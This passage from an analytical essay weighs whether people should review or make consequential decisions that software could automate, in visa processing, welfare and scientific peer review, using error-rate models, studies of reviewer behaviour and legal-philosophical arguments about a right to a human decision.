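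Frequent disagreement with the machine is no better a sign of good oversight than frequent agreement. The reviewers in the example change 485 of 10,000 outputs, yet accepting every output unchecked would leave fewer errors. Telling officers to be more sceptical may not help. If it raised the share of errors they caught to 60% but doubled the rate of wrongful overturns to 6%, the errors left would rise to 770.

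### Reviewing only the refusals

The result changes if reviewers check only the outputs most likely to be wrong. Suppose the software refuses 2,000 of the 10,000 applicants, and 300 of those refusals are mistakes. The other 200 errors are among its 8,000 approvals. As before, reviewers catch 40% of errors and wrongly overturn 3% of correct outputs.

| | Wrong refusals | Wrong approvals | Total errors | Total if a wrong refusal counts three times |
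|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 300 | 200 | 500 | 1,100 |
| People review every case | 414 | 171 | 585 | 1,413 |
| People review only refusals | 180 | 251 | 431 | 791 |

Reviewing only the refusals reduces total errors because 15% of refusals are wrong, compared with 2.5% of approvals. Most of the harm from reviewing everything comes from officers wrongly refusing 234 people whom the software had correctly approved. This is a practical reason to use systems like those in Canada and Australia, which can approve applications but not refuse them, apart from the principle that software should not refuse anyone.

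Whether reviewing refusals does more good than harm depends on where the software makes its mistakes. If 5% of the refusals and 5% of the approvals were wrong, reviewing the 2,000 refusals would prevent 40 wrong refusals but create 57 wrong approvals, adding more errors than it removed. The review would still be worthwhile if a wrong refusal did more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a wrong approval. That is easy to believe when the refused person misses a parent's funeral and the wrongly approved person is a tourist who stays an extra month, but less obvious when the wrongly approved person poses a security risk.

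Some evidence suggests that many refusals are wrong, at least in welfare. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026) cites an estimate that 44% of SNAP denials are incorrect. These errors come from the existing system, not a new AI, so they are also a reason not to assume that human decisions are correct.

Errors have different consequences in peer review. In the "la Caixa" Foundation's 2022 test, the people who checked the flagged proposals missed the only wrong flag and overturned 26% of the correct ones. But overturning a correct flag only sent the proposal to ordinary peer review, so the checkers could be lenient. Having people check only the rejections would save a conference less work, since ICML, for example, rejects nearly three-quarters of its papers.

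An average catch rate can also hide differences between groups of applicants. Suppose the 300 wrong refusals are split equally between two groups, and officers catch 50% of them in group A but only 20% in group B, because they already doubt group B's applicants and so accept the software's refusals more readily. They catch 35% overall, but 75 people in group A are still wrongly refused, compared with 120 in group B. Selective adherence can therefore make review unfair even where review reduces errors.

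### What makes reviewers better at it

A good measure helps reviewers catch a larger share of errors without overturning a larger share of correct outputs. Giving reviewers more time is the obvious option, though none of the experiments described here varied the time allowed. Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that a four-minute limit could have changed their results. A visa office can give officers more time for each file by having them review fewer. Spending two minutes on each of 10,000 files takes about 333 hours, the same as spending ten minutes on each of the 2,000 refusals among them.

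Independent judgement has better support. Baum and Laux observe that two people in the same position can differ in whether they form a view independently of the system, and that their value as a check often depends on this. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) discusses cognitive forcing functions, which are interface features that make people think before they accept a recommendation. It cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that such features reduced over-reliance compared with simply explaining the AI's advice, although people liked them less.

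ICLR uses the same idea when it makes reviewers write an assessment before they turn to an LLM. Visa officers who must first read the whole file save little time by using software, but they could limit the method to refusals or a random sample. Writing an assessment first may also make people reluctant to abandon a wrong opinion, which would lead them to overturn more correct outputs.

Researchers can measure both effects if they know which advice is wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes such an experiment with American military cadets and members of the public. Participants classified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, saw a recommendation that was randomly right or wrong, and could then change their answer. The same design would work with old visa files for which a panel had agreed on the correct outcome.

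Explanations of the AI's reasoning have a poor record of helping people catch its errors. The Dutch police officers did not trust the software more when it came with explanations. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made mock parole decisions with and without explanations of how fair the AI's advice was. They agreed with the AI 56.6% of the time with the explanations and 58.9% without them, a difference that could easily be chance. The comparison also combined agreement with right and wrong advice, so it couldn't show whether the explanations helped people tell the two apart.

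Evidence that a reviewer can check seems more useful. Worledge and colleagues cite research in which explanations that let people verify an answer reduced over-reliance, while free-form explanations increased it, so they designed their assistant to provide citations. They didn't test it without citations, so it is unclear how much the citations contributed to the improvement. Like the summaries of asylum interviews, citations also can't show what was left out.

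Reviewers also rarely learn what they missed, and known test errors would address this. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they got no feedback on their own or the software's performance. A visa office could add files with a known mistake to an officer's queue and tell the officer afterwards which ones they missed. It would also need to include files that the software got right, or officers would learn to overturn everything suspicious, and to make sure that no test file led to a real refusal. A conference could do the same with planted flaws in papers, like those AAAI used to test its AI reviewer. None of the experiments here tested whether this makes reviewers more accurate.

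Overseers need the authority to disagree, but it does little by itself. Green points out that officials in most high-stakes settings already have it and tend to use it badly. It can also be hard to use, as it was when British officers needed a manager's approval to grant a red-rated application. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed saw themselves as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the software. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers such guidance, along with data on their own performance. Both recommendations are sensible responses to the interviews, but the experiment did not test them.

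A record of overrides is the most useful measure of whether review works, because the condition above is met when more than half of the overrides are right. An office can check this without knowing the machine's error rate. It can ask a panel to judge a random sample of the cases in which officers disagreed with the software, hiding which answer was the officer's. In the example, 41% of the overrides are right, and a sample of 200 would usually be enough to show that the figure is below half. Judging overturned refusals and overturned approvals separately would tell the office more, since officers are right in 70% of the cases where they overturn a refusal but only 25% of those where they overturn an approval.

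The record won't reveal errors that officers and software both made, so the panel should also review some cases where they agreed. Who sees the record may also affect officers' decisions. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an online experiment in which people classified images with AI recommendations. Concern about how their use of AI looked to others led them to use it 4.5 percentage points less, and their accuracy fell by 2.7 points. An officer whose manager counts overrides might likewise disagree with the software to look diligent, or agree with it to avoid questions. The office would get more reliable data if the panel used the record to judge the system and kept it out of officers' appraisals.

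## The case for requiring a person to decide

A person who checks a machine's decisions can make them less accurate, so a rule that a person must decide needs reasons other than accuracy. Defenders of such a rule argue that someone should answer for the decision, that a person can notice when a case does not fit its category, that a state owes people a decision by someone able to understand them, and that researchers review papers as a service to one another.

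Except for the argument about researchers, these arguments also appear in the legal debate over a "right to a human decision". In *From digital rights to international human rights*, Shany finds versions of this right well beyond Europe, including in a Chinese data protection law of 2021 and an African Union convention in force since 2023. Some versions ban certain automated decisions, some let people opt out of them, and some give only a right of appeal.

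Shany (2023), in *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*, judges proposed human rights by the justifications that earlier ones relied on: moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. Shany expects this right to win recognition. By contrast, Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right fails on every ground offered for it, from accuracy to individual dignity.

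### Responsibility

1. Someone must be able to answer for a consequential decision to the person it affects.
2. A machine cannot answer for what it decides.
3. Only someone who decided the particular case can answer for it.
4. So a person must decide each case.

Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, defends the first two premises for judges. To answer for a ruling, a judge must be able to weigh reasons and commit to the law, to applying it faithfully, and to the particular result. An AI system can produce a ruling but makes no such commitments. Better AI would not obviously change this, because even a system that argued very well for its refusals could not lose a job or pay compensation.

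Tasioulas thinks people value a judge's answerability even when they believe the judge got the case wrong. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami reports that offenders prefer a human judge even if they know that a human might make more errors. But the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, whom Tasioulas criticises, values a judge's sense of responsibility only as a means to fair and sound results. If Volokh is right, the argument from answerability is about accuracy, and it would fail if a machine were accurate enough.

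The third premise is the weakest, because the person who decides a case may have little control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives the example of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room did not show the water level directly, and operators relied on a misleading reading, so they shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor's core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had ignored recurring problems with the filters, one of which clogged and set off the accident. Elish calls the operators a "moral crumple zone" because they absorbed the blame and protected the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

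A visa officer could end up in the same position. If an AI summary omits an employer's letter and the office allows three minutes per file, the officer who signs the refusal has little chance of noticing. The ministry chose the software and set the time limit. Unlike the officer, it can also compensate the applicant, reopen every case with the same fault and withdraw the software. The ministry therefore seems the better party to answer for the mistake, and the officer's signature may mainly give it someone else to blame.

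Tasioulas replies that answering for a system differs from answering for a decision. The people who designed or adopted the software answer to everyone it affects as a group, while a judge answers directly to the person in the case. A minister can defend software by showing that it is right 95% of the time, but an applicant cannot learn from that figure why it refused them.

The reply shows that someone should be responsible for the decision in each case, but not that this person must have made the first decision. If software refuses an applicant and an official then re-examines the whole file, the official can explain the refusal and take responsibility for it, or reverse it. The need for a responsible person therefore supports a right of appeal to a person more clearly than it supports requiring a person to make the first decision.

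### Individual judgement

1. Rules and statistical models sort people into categories.
2. Some people do not fit their category, in ways nobody foresaw.
3. A person can notice this, and a machine cannot.
4. Officials who decide cases do notice it.
5. So a person must decide each case.

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgement can serve individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits without generalising from earlier ones. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, similarly argues that predictive algorithms draw their authority from facts about populations, which conflicts with the law's commitment to individualised justice.

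The data scientist Cathy O'Neil describes how Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. No one noticed the mistake until one conscientious person looked into the result.

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) discusses Taylor's case and disputes the premise that only people can judge each case individually. Software can take account of any relevant information that is reasonably available, and good human judgement also depends on generalisations. An officer who doubts a 38-year-old accountant's plan to study data science is relying on a generalisation about accountants. A modern LLM could also take account of the letter from the accountant's employer that explains the plan.

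Huq takes a narrower version of the worry more seriously, and illustrates it with a laptop whose screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, can reasonably guess that the screen is blue, while a friend who walks past sees its colour. If both think it is blue but it is red, the owner was merely unlucky, while the friend may have a problem with their eyesight. Evidence like the owner's is good enough for a prediction but a poor basis for punishing someone. It would be the same whether or not they had done anything wrong, so the punishment would not deter anyone.

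On this view, statistics about similar travellers might justify predicting that a tourist will overstay, but they would not justify finding that this tourist forged a bank statement. Huq still doesn't think this supports a general right to a human decision, because machines can also use individual evidence and governments mostly use machine learning to make predictions.

It is also doubtful that officials notice unusual cases, since officers with heavy caseloads, like those in Canada who reportedly spend under two minutes on a file, rarely have time to look. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada for AI to draft rulings on contested unemployment benefits, which would cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would sign the draft, or revise it and have the agency investigate the discrepancy. The referee could read the draft in five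 minutes but would probably not have time to find out what it omits.

This objection is about staffing, so a defender of human judgement can reply that governments should give officials more time. That is fair for some cases, but no visa office could spend three hours on every tourist. Sending only the unusual cases to people would take less time. The software can't be trusted to find all of them, though, because its designers did not prepare it for exceptions they didn't foresee. Often only the applicant knows that a case is unusual, so an office would need to let applicants say so and have an official read what they wrote.

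More discretion can also make decisions less consistent. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines advisory, and according to Huq, differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places. Binns also recognises that individual justice has to coexist with consistency. Tasioulas replies that departing from a rule is not arbitrary if there is a good reason for it and officials reliably recognise such reasons. The reply is sound in principle, but Huq's example suggests that judges who gain discretion may not meet that condition.

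### Respect

1. A state should treat the people under its power as able to give and understand reasons.
2. This requires a decision-maker who weighs their reasons and gives them the real reasons for the result.
3. A machine cannot do this.
4. A human decision-maker treats them with more respect.
5. So a person must decide each case.

Tasioulas uses Plato's example of two kinds of doctor. One treats slaves, prescribes by trial and error, explains nothing and hurries off to the next patient. The other treats free citizens, learns from them, explains the illness and prescribes nothing without their consent. Even if both doctors prescribed the same medicine, the free patients would be better treated, because they take part in their own cure.

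Reasons serve a similar purpose in a legal decision, since they help the person affected understand and challenge it and show that someone considered their arguments. But they have to be the reasons that produced the result. Tasioulas cites a system trained to tell wolves from huskies that relied on whether there was snow in the picture. It may have been right nearly every time, but the snow did not justify its answers. Software could likewise refuse a visa because of a correlation, then write a legally flawless explanation that played no part in the decision. Tasioulas suggests this may be "a fool's gold version" of a justified decision.

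Critics of automated decisions often make similar appeals to dignity. Shany reports the complaint that algorithms lack empathy and replace people with their "data shadows". In *AI in the Courtroom*, Lefley considers whether the right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights requires a human judge, and takes dignity to include protection from dehumanisation. Lefley is writing about courts, however, and visa applicants usually never meet the official who decides their case.

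Huq disputes the assumption that human decisions are more respectful. An official is a powerful stranger who may hear a person's flaws aired, rank them quickly and simply dislike them. Many people might find an impersonal machine less humiliating. Huq adds that human reasoning is often as opaque as software, and that governments take many important actions without giving reasons. The remaining case for human decisions may be little more than an aesthetic preference for dealing with people, which the next generation may not share. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* also suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade.

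In reply, Tasioulas argues that a human decision at least offers the possibility of real reasons and dialogue, which gives people something to hope for even when officials fall short. This is little comfort to someone who receives a stock phrase after a two-minute review. The possibility is worth more if the applicant can insist on it in court, as in Canada's *Safarian* case.

Another reply, in Solove and Matsumi's *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2023), is that the flaws in human decisions don't by themselves show that machines would be better, because deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations. This is a good answer to anyone who treats a list of human failings as proof, but it doesn't answer Huq's point that an encounter with an official can itself be degrading.

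The argument from respect also has to apply to people outside the state's political community. Tasioulas finds part of the value of law in reciprocity, in which officials and citizens guide themselves by the same law and recognise one another as able to do so. This reciprocity holds partly among members of one political community and partly among human beings in general. Most visa applicants can claim only the second kind, which still entitles them to real reasons but gives them less than citizens can claim from one another.

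Some applicants may mainly want to talk to a person, whether or not a person makes the decision. Shany's *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction* treats this as a separate possible right. A visa office could meet it with a staffed telephone line, but that would not replace an official who can change the result.

### Professional community

1. Researchers exchange reviews as colleagues, and do not merely measure the quality of papers.
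2. Authors and chairs can question a human reviewer, who can change their mind.
3. Disagreement between reviewers tells the chair something about the paper.
4. Machines cannot take part in this exchange.
5. So researchers must decide which papers to accept.

This argument applies only to peer review. A visa officer has no professional relationship with an applicant, and a state would not want officers' disagreements to determine who gets a visa.

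The claim that reviewers answer questions is easy to dispute, because authors usually don't know who reviewed their paper and many reviewers are too busy to reply at length. Some reviews come from LLMs rather than colleagues. Disagreement among reviewers is also less informative than it seems, because some of it, like that between the two NeurIPS committees in 2021, is probably due to chance.

Anonymity hides a reviewer's name from the authors but not from the area chair, who can ask the reviewer to defend a criticism and discount it if the defence is poor. Rushed reviewing is a real problem, but it is as much a reason to give each reviewer fewer papers as to replace the reviewers.

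A newer objection is that software, like a colleague, could answer questions. Jayaram and colleagues' proposed AIrXiv would include rounds of automated rebuttal, so an AI reviewer there could presumably withdraw a mistaken criticism. But when authors convince a human reviewer, that reviewer may use the idea in later research, teaching and reviews. An AI reviewer's concession usually affects only the paper under review.

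Reviewing papers also maintains researchers' ability to judge them. Tasioulas worries that judges who stop making real decisions will lose skills that hypothetical discussion can't replace, and will then be unable to scrutinise the machines that replaced them. The same could happen in a research field, where younger members learn to review largely by reviewing. Conferences therefore have a reason to keep some human reviewing even if AI reviews become better. A few human reviews per paper, or human reviews of only some papers, might be enough to preserve the skill.

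Human reviewers disagree with one another more than AI reviewers do. That is a good reason to have several people review a paper, but it doesn't show that a person must make the final decision.

### Two visa refusals

A tourist applies for a visa to a country whose law requires a passport valid for three months after the trip. The tourist's passport expires one month after the trip, and the software refuses the application.

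Individual judgement adds nothing in this case because, as Huq points out, a fixed rule makes only certain facts relevant, and an official who learned more about the tourist could not act on it. Having a person decide also adds little in the way of respect, since the software can tell the tourist which date is wrong, and that is the real reason for the refusal. Tasioulas accepts that older AI, which follows rules people can state in ordinary language, may avoid the problem of missing or false explanations.

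The argument from responsibility still has some force, because the software may have misread the date or missed the tourist's new passport, and someone should be able to check for such errors and correct them. But having an officer review every such refusal beforehand would mostly waste time, and the tourist can usually renew the passport and apply again. A quick appeal to a person is enough. If the law let officials waive the rule for someone visiting a dying parent, the case would no longer depend on a fixed rule, and an official would have to consider any request for a waiver.

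In the harder case, a woman who lives legally in a country applies for her husband to join her and their young child. The couple married soon after they met, have few photographs together and share no bank account. The software classifies the marriage as a probable sham and refuses the application.

Whether a marriage is genuine is an open-ended legal question, and the couple may have a good explanation that no designer foresaw, for example that their community avoids photographs. A refusal also implies that the couple lied, which makes it more than a prediction. By the reasoning in Huq's laptop example, facts about similar couples are weak grounds for such an accusation. An LLM could examine the individual evidence, but there would still be no person who had heard the couple's explanation and was prepared to tell them that they were lying.

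*Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) argues that when someone's fundamental interests are at stake, especially life or liberty, respect for dignity requires a moral agent to own the decision. A machine's decision would then be unjust even if human experts agreed with it. Family life is arguably such an interest. The argument depends on a strong view of dignity that Huq would reject, but it explains why many people would object even to a correct automated refusal in this case. Verfassungsblog's *Automating International Human Rights Adjudication in Strasbourg and Beyond* (2025) takes a similar position on human rights courts, and accepts AI recommendations only if people are free to reject or modify them.

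If an appeal took a year, this couple would lose a year together and the child would spend that year without a father, even if the appeal succeeded. A person should therefore decide before the refusal takes effect.

Huq's concern about humiliation still applies, since an official who tests a marriage may ask intimate questions. Software could spare many couples these questions by approving the clear cases. The arguments from individual judgement and respect give people little reason to object to an automatic approval, so they support requiring a human decision only for refusals, as Canada already does. To satisfy these arguments, however, the official would need enough time to read the couple's explanation and the freedom to accept it.

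### A checked proof and an important paper

If a paper contains a proof written in a formal language and a computer has checked every step, asking reviewers to check the steps again would only introduce mistakes. Volokh's advice on automated judges, "consider the output, not the method", works well here because, once a proof passes the check, it doesn't matter whether it came from a person, an AI or a lucky guess. Tasioulas shows that this advice has limits in law.

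Someone still has to compare the paper's claim with the statement the computer checked. A paper might announce a result about all networks when the checked statement covers only networks without loops. An LLM can do much of this comparison. If reviewers disagreed about whether the proof was correct, the disagreement would show only that one of them was wrong. The argument from professional community therefore doesn't require a person to decide whether the proof is correct. A person should be available if the authors think the checker rejected their proof because of a software fault.

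A conference has limited space, so it has to judge whether a result is important enough for its members to spend time on. No computer can check this, partly because the answer depends on what researchers want to understand and what they go on to do with the result. If one reviewer finds a theorem beautiful and another finds it pointless, the chair learns that the field is divided, which may be a reason to include the paper in the program.

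AAAI's AI reviewer judged significance poorly, but better models could do this well. An AI system might predict which papers researchers will cite in ten years better than reviewers can. The professional argument would still hold, because the prediction is about what researchers will value, and a field could reasonably want to work that out for itself. A model trained on past preferences would also tend to favour work similar to what researchers already valued, a weakness the "la Caixa" Foundation's models share.

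One objection to this argument is that it protects insiders. Reviewers' views of importance can reflect fashion or rivalry, and outsiders may do better with an AI with no personal ties in the field. This is a good reason to show chairs an AI assessment as a second opinion, but not to let the AI decide, because outsiders would then be judged by preferences the model had learned from the same field.

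Authors can't claim a human judgement of their paper's importance the way the separated couple can claim a human decision, because authors can submit elsewhere. Some would accept an AI's verdict in exchange for a faster answer. Under this argument, the claim belongs to the field, whose members have an interest in continuing to set its direction. An opt-out therefore suits visa applicants better than authors. If most authors chose the AI, the field would stop judging its own work, even though no individual had been wronged.

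### Decision or appeal

The responsibility argument alone supports only a human appeal, because an official who re-examines a case can answer for it. The individual judgement argument supports having a person decide if the law leaves something to judge, and otherwise supports only a check for mistakes. The respect argument supports having a person decide before a refusal that does serious and lasting harm, and an appeal with real reasons in smaller matters. The professional community argument supports having people decide which work is important, but not whether a checked proof is correct.

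An appeal that works is often enough. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, alongside rules that govern AI systems as a whole.

Huq is sceptical of appeals too. People with more money and education are more likely to use them, whether or not their complaints are good. Dishonest applicants will appeal along with honest ones, and officials can't easily tell them apart. Reversing a correct decision may also harm others, as when an undeserving claimant gets a benefit that a needy person could have had. Correcting cases one at a time may delay a better fix for the software. Huq would give people a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision", and would rely more on audits and testing than on individual review.

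These are strong reasons not to rely on appeals alone, but audits also depend on appeals. An audit of housing decisions would catch an error like the one in Catherine Taylor's case only if someone discovered that her record was wrong, and she was the person most likely to know. Huq accepts that individual reviews can help reveal faults in the system. An office could therefore treat each successful appeal as a possible sign of a wider problem and look for other people affected by the same fault, including those who never complained.

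This would also reduce, but not remove, the advantage of better-resourced applicants. An office could reduce it further by sending a random sample of uncontested refusals to the officials who hear appeals. Adam-Prassl's proposal to involve people "before, after, and above the loop" allows for this arrangement, and also has people shape the system before it is used and supervise it as a whole.

For an appeal to replace a human decision, applicants have to know that software refused them and why. The official has to start from the evidence rather than the software's conclusion, and must have the authority to reverse the result. A later reversal must also be able to repair the applicant's loss, or the office must suspend the refusal until the appeal is over. Suspension would help someone who faces losing a visa they already hold, as Mr D did in Australia, but it would not help the couple, because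 suspending a refusal does not let the husband in.

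## The case for letting a machine decide

People who want to automate these decisions mostly point to flaws in how people make them now. Officials and reviewers treat similar cases differently, keep people waiting, make mistakes and sometimes take bribes.

### Consistency

1. Like cases should get like decisions.
2. People decide like cases differently.
3. Software applies the same standard to every case.
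4. So software should decide.

The evidence that people are inconsistent is strong, and the most striking figures come from American asylum courts. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, in *Refugee Roulette* (2007), examined 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges. A Colombian applicant in Miami had a 5% chance of winning asylum before one judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building. The gaps persist in *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), a report on about six years of decisions by TRAC, a research project that collects court records. One San Francisco judge granted 4.8% of claims and another 97.1%. In New York the range was 2.6% to 92.4%.

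TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* argues that if a court assigns cases at random, each judge who hears enough of them gets an equivalent mix, so the merits of the cases can't explain why judges' grant rates differ. Assignment isn't always random, and some judges hear more detained applicants than others, but only an extraordinary caseload could explain a gap of 92 points. Visa officers may differ less than asylum judges because more of their cases are routine.

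NeurIPS ran the same peer review experiment in 2014 and 2021, each time sending about a tenth of its submissions to two committees that worked independently. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) analyses the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the second.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
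|---|---|---|
| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | About half | About half |

Some of these papers were close calls. Disagreement in the 2021 figures falls to 16% if we count as agreement any decision that the area chair had marked as able to go either way. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions. Individual reviewers differ too. *DeepInstructor* (2026) compared 112,001 pairs of ICLR reviewers who had judged the same paper. Only 33.9% of the pairs gave the same score, and 19.7% gave scores at least four points apart.

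Software is less consistent than its supporters tend to assume. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports a University of Auckland study in which AI models reviewed ICLR papers ten times each. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave identical scores for only 56.5% of the papers. Ten identical scores is a much harder test than agreement between two reviewers. Any two of the model's runs must have agreed on at least 56.5% of the papers, while two people agree about a third of the time. The model was therefore inconsistent, but probably less so than the human reviewers.

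The more serious objection is that a single model repeats its mistake in every case. Suppose 1,000 honest freelancers apply for visas and ten officers take 100 each. One officer distrusts freelance income and refuses all 100. Those applicants can apply again and will probably get a different officer. If one program decided every case and had the same flaw, it would refuse all 1,000, and applying again wouldn't help. Cortes and Lawrence make this point about papers. Two committees that accepted whichever papers had the most references would agree perfectly and still be wrong, while differences in reviewers' errors can keep a whole type of paper from being shut out.

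Models do make errors of this kind. Verma had six OpenAI models review 137 papers from a 2017 language-processing conference that accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions. Four of the models accepted nearly all of the papers. Averaging several ratings from the same model doesn't solve the problem. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) averaged up to five ratings from GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, and counted a score of 6 or more as an acceptance. The model's agreement with the real decisions stayed at about 0.05, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, because it rated nearly everything too highly. Moving the cutoff so that the model rejected a realistic share of papers raised agreement to between 0.25 and 0.35. A conference can correct general leniency this way, but a bias against one kind of paper is much harder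 to detect.

However, human errors cancel out only in the totals. The 100 freelancers whom the harsh officer refused gain nothing from the other nine officers' fairness. A shared flaw is also easier to find and fix, because a tester can send the program invented applications from freelancers, and one correction helps everyone. The objection is a good reason to test software on unusual groups and to give people a way around it, but a weaker reason to keep a system in which the outcome depends on which officer handles the file.

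### Capacity

1. Waiting for a decision harms people.
2. There are too few qualified people to decide quickly.
3. Software can decide almost at once.
4. So software should decide.

Canada had 327,980 undecided visitor visa applications at the end of July 2026, according to IRCC's *Key numbers on Canadian immigration* (2026). The department had been finishing about 219,000 a month, so the queue was roughly six weeks of work. But waits vary widely by country. Nairametrics' *Canada visitor visa processing time for Nigerians rises to 103 days* (2026) reports an October estimate of 103 days for applicants in Nigeria and 18 for those in the United States. A Nigerian who applied that month to attend a Christmas wedding could expect an answer in late January.

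The department had 1,508,675 undecided applications across all its programmes on 30 September (Kumar, *Canada's immigration backlog drops to 1.5 mn applications in Sept*, 2026). Many of these are not late. At the end of March, 935,000 of 2,154,300 applications had exceeded the department's own service standards, according to Immigration News Canada's *New Canada Immigration Backlog Update Shows Demand Surge In 2026* (2026). The department has since redesigned its statistics page, which no longer gives this figure (CIC News, 2026), so it is hard to tell how much of the current queue is late.

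Automation would do little for part of the queue. Of about 716,600 permanent residence applications pending in July, roughly 250,000 were waiting for a place under Canada's annual targets, so faster decisions would not let those applicants arrive any sooner.

The shortage of people is clearer in peer review. Between 2025 and 2026, submissions to ICLR rose by 68%, from 11,603 to 19,525, while the number of reviewers rose by only 18%, according to ICLR (2026). The preprint repository arXiv, which moderates papers but doesn't review them in depth, received a record 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, according to The Insider (2026). Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026) puts the number of volunteer moderators at 150 to 300, which works out to about 135 to 270 papers each that month.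 AI reviews, which cost under a dollar each in AAAI's trial, would ease the shortage.

But a faster and cheaper process can attract more cases. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, a paper that one committee rejected had a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other. If every attempt were independent and had the same odds, an author who resubmitted a rejected paper five times would have a 55% chance of getting it accepted. The real figure is lower, because a paper that keeps failing is probably weak. Still, authors could make dozens of attempts a year if reviews took a day, instead of the few they can make when reviews take months.

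The objection matters most where a person still has to act or where places are limited. If quick decisions encourage more tourists to apply and software handles the applications well, the increase is a benefit. But where people hear the appeals, twice as many applications will bring them roughly twice as many cases, and in a programme with a quota, extra applicants only lengthen the queue.

Organisers can also limit demand instead of automating decisions. For 2027, ICLR capped each author at 20 papers and allowed newcomers only one paper on which no author is qualified to review. About 20% of its 2026 submissions had no such author, and those that reached full review succeeded about half as often as papers with authors on the programme committee. ICLR acknowledges that the caps will hurt some junior researchers with several good papers. Even with these caps, ICLR 2027 received about 60,000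 submissions. Hiemstra (2026), who calls AI reviewing "completely insane", suggests that conferences should invite their speakers instead. That would solve the shortage of reviewers, but would give whoever issues the invitations far more power than any area chair has now.

### Accuracy

1. Decisions should contain as few harmful errors as possible.
2. Software makes fewer errors than the people who decide now.
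3. A person who can overrule better software adds more errors than they remove.
4. So a human veto costs applicants, and software should decide alone.

A human veto makes decisions less accurate whenever fewer than half of the overrides are right, and that becomes more likely as software improves. Anyone who defends a veto in that situation has to tell some qualified applicants that they were refused for the sake of having a person involved. The argument therefore depends on whether the software is more accurate than people.

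Judged against past decisions, AI reviewers of scientific papers come close to human ones. Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewerToo*, ran a panel of AI reviewers with different styles on 1,963 ICLR 2025 submissions. The panel's combined verdict matched the conference's decision 81.8% of the time, compared with 83.9% for the average human reviewer. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) found a correlation of 0.58 to 0.61 between AI scores and average human scores. The two NeurIPS committees of 2021 had a correlation of 0.59 with each other, so AI scores appear to predict a committee's view about as well as a second committee would. But the AI figure comes from only 64 papers, chosen to cover the whole range of scores, which tends to raise the correlation.

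Other tests are less favourable. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found that AI reviewers missed errors, inflated scores and described figures they had not been given. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) asked GPT-4o, now an old model, to judge papers from two 2024 finance meetings. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 44% higher chance of publication in a top journal within two years. This predictive power came mostly from the model's ratings of correctness and exposition, while its ratings of a paper's contribution added little.

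Most of these comparisons treat past decisions as correct, but those decisions are often wrong. Among papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence found no correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations. They did find one among rejected papers, so the reviewers were better at recognising weak work than at ranking strong work. Citations are an imperfect measure too, but software that matched the reviewers' scores perfectly would reproduce some of their arbitrariness along with their skill.

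The problem is worse in asylum cases. CGRS (2025), a refugee law centre, cites research that traced many denials to overly restrictive readings of the law and to "patterns of incompetence and bias". *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions* (2017) studied whether machine learning could predict asylum rulings, and noted that they differed widely by judge, region and nationality. A program that predicted them well might have learned which judges tend to refuse which applicants.

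Even the share of denials changes over time. American judges denied 94% of asylum cases in June 2026, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026). A program that denied everyone would have matched about 62% of decisions in August 2024 and 94% in June 2026. Its measured accuracy would have risen by about 32 points although the program had not changed.

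A law can also leave officials to weigh its competing aims. Visa rules are meant to serve tourism, family life and border control at once, and no data can establish how many overstays a country should accept to avoid one wrong refusal. A supporter of automation can reply that officers already make this trade-off silently, and differently from one another, whereas software needs an explicit threshold, which a parliament can debate. This is a good reply if the government publishes the threshold. People still make the most important decision when they set the threshold, but they make it in advance and for all applicants at once.

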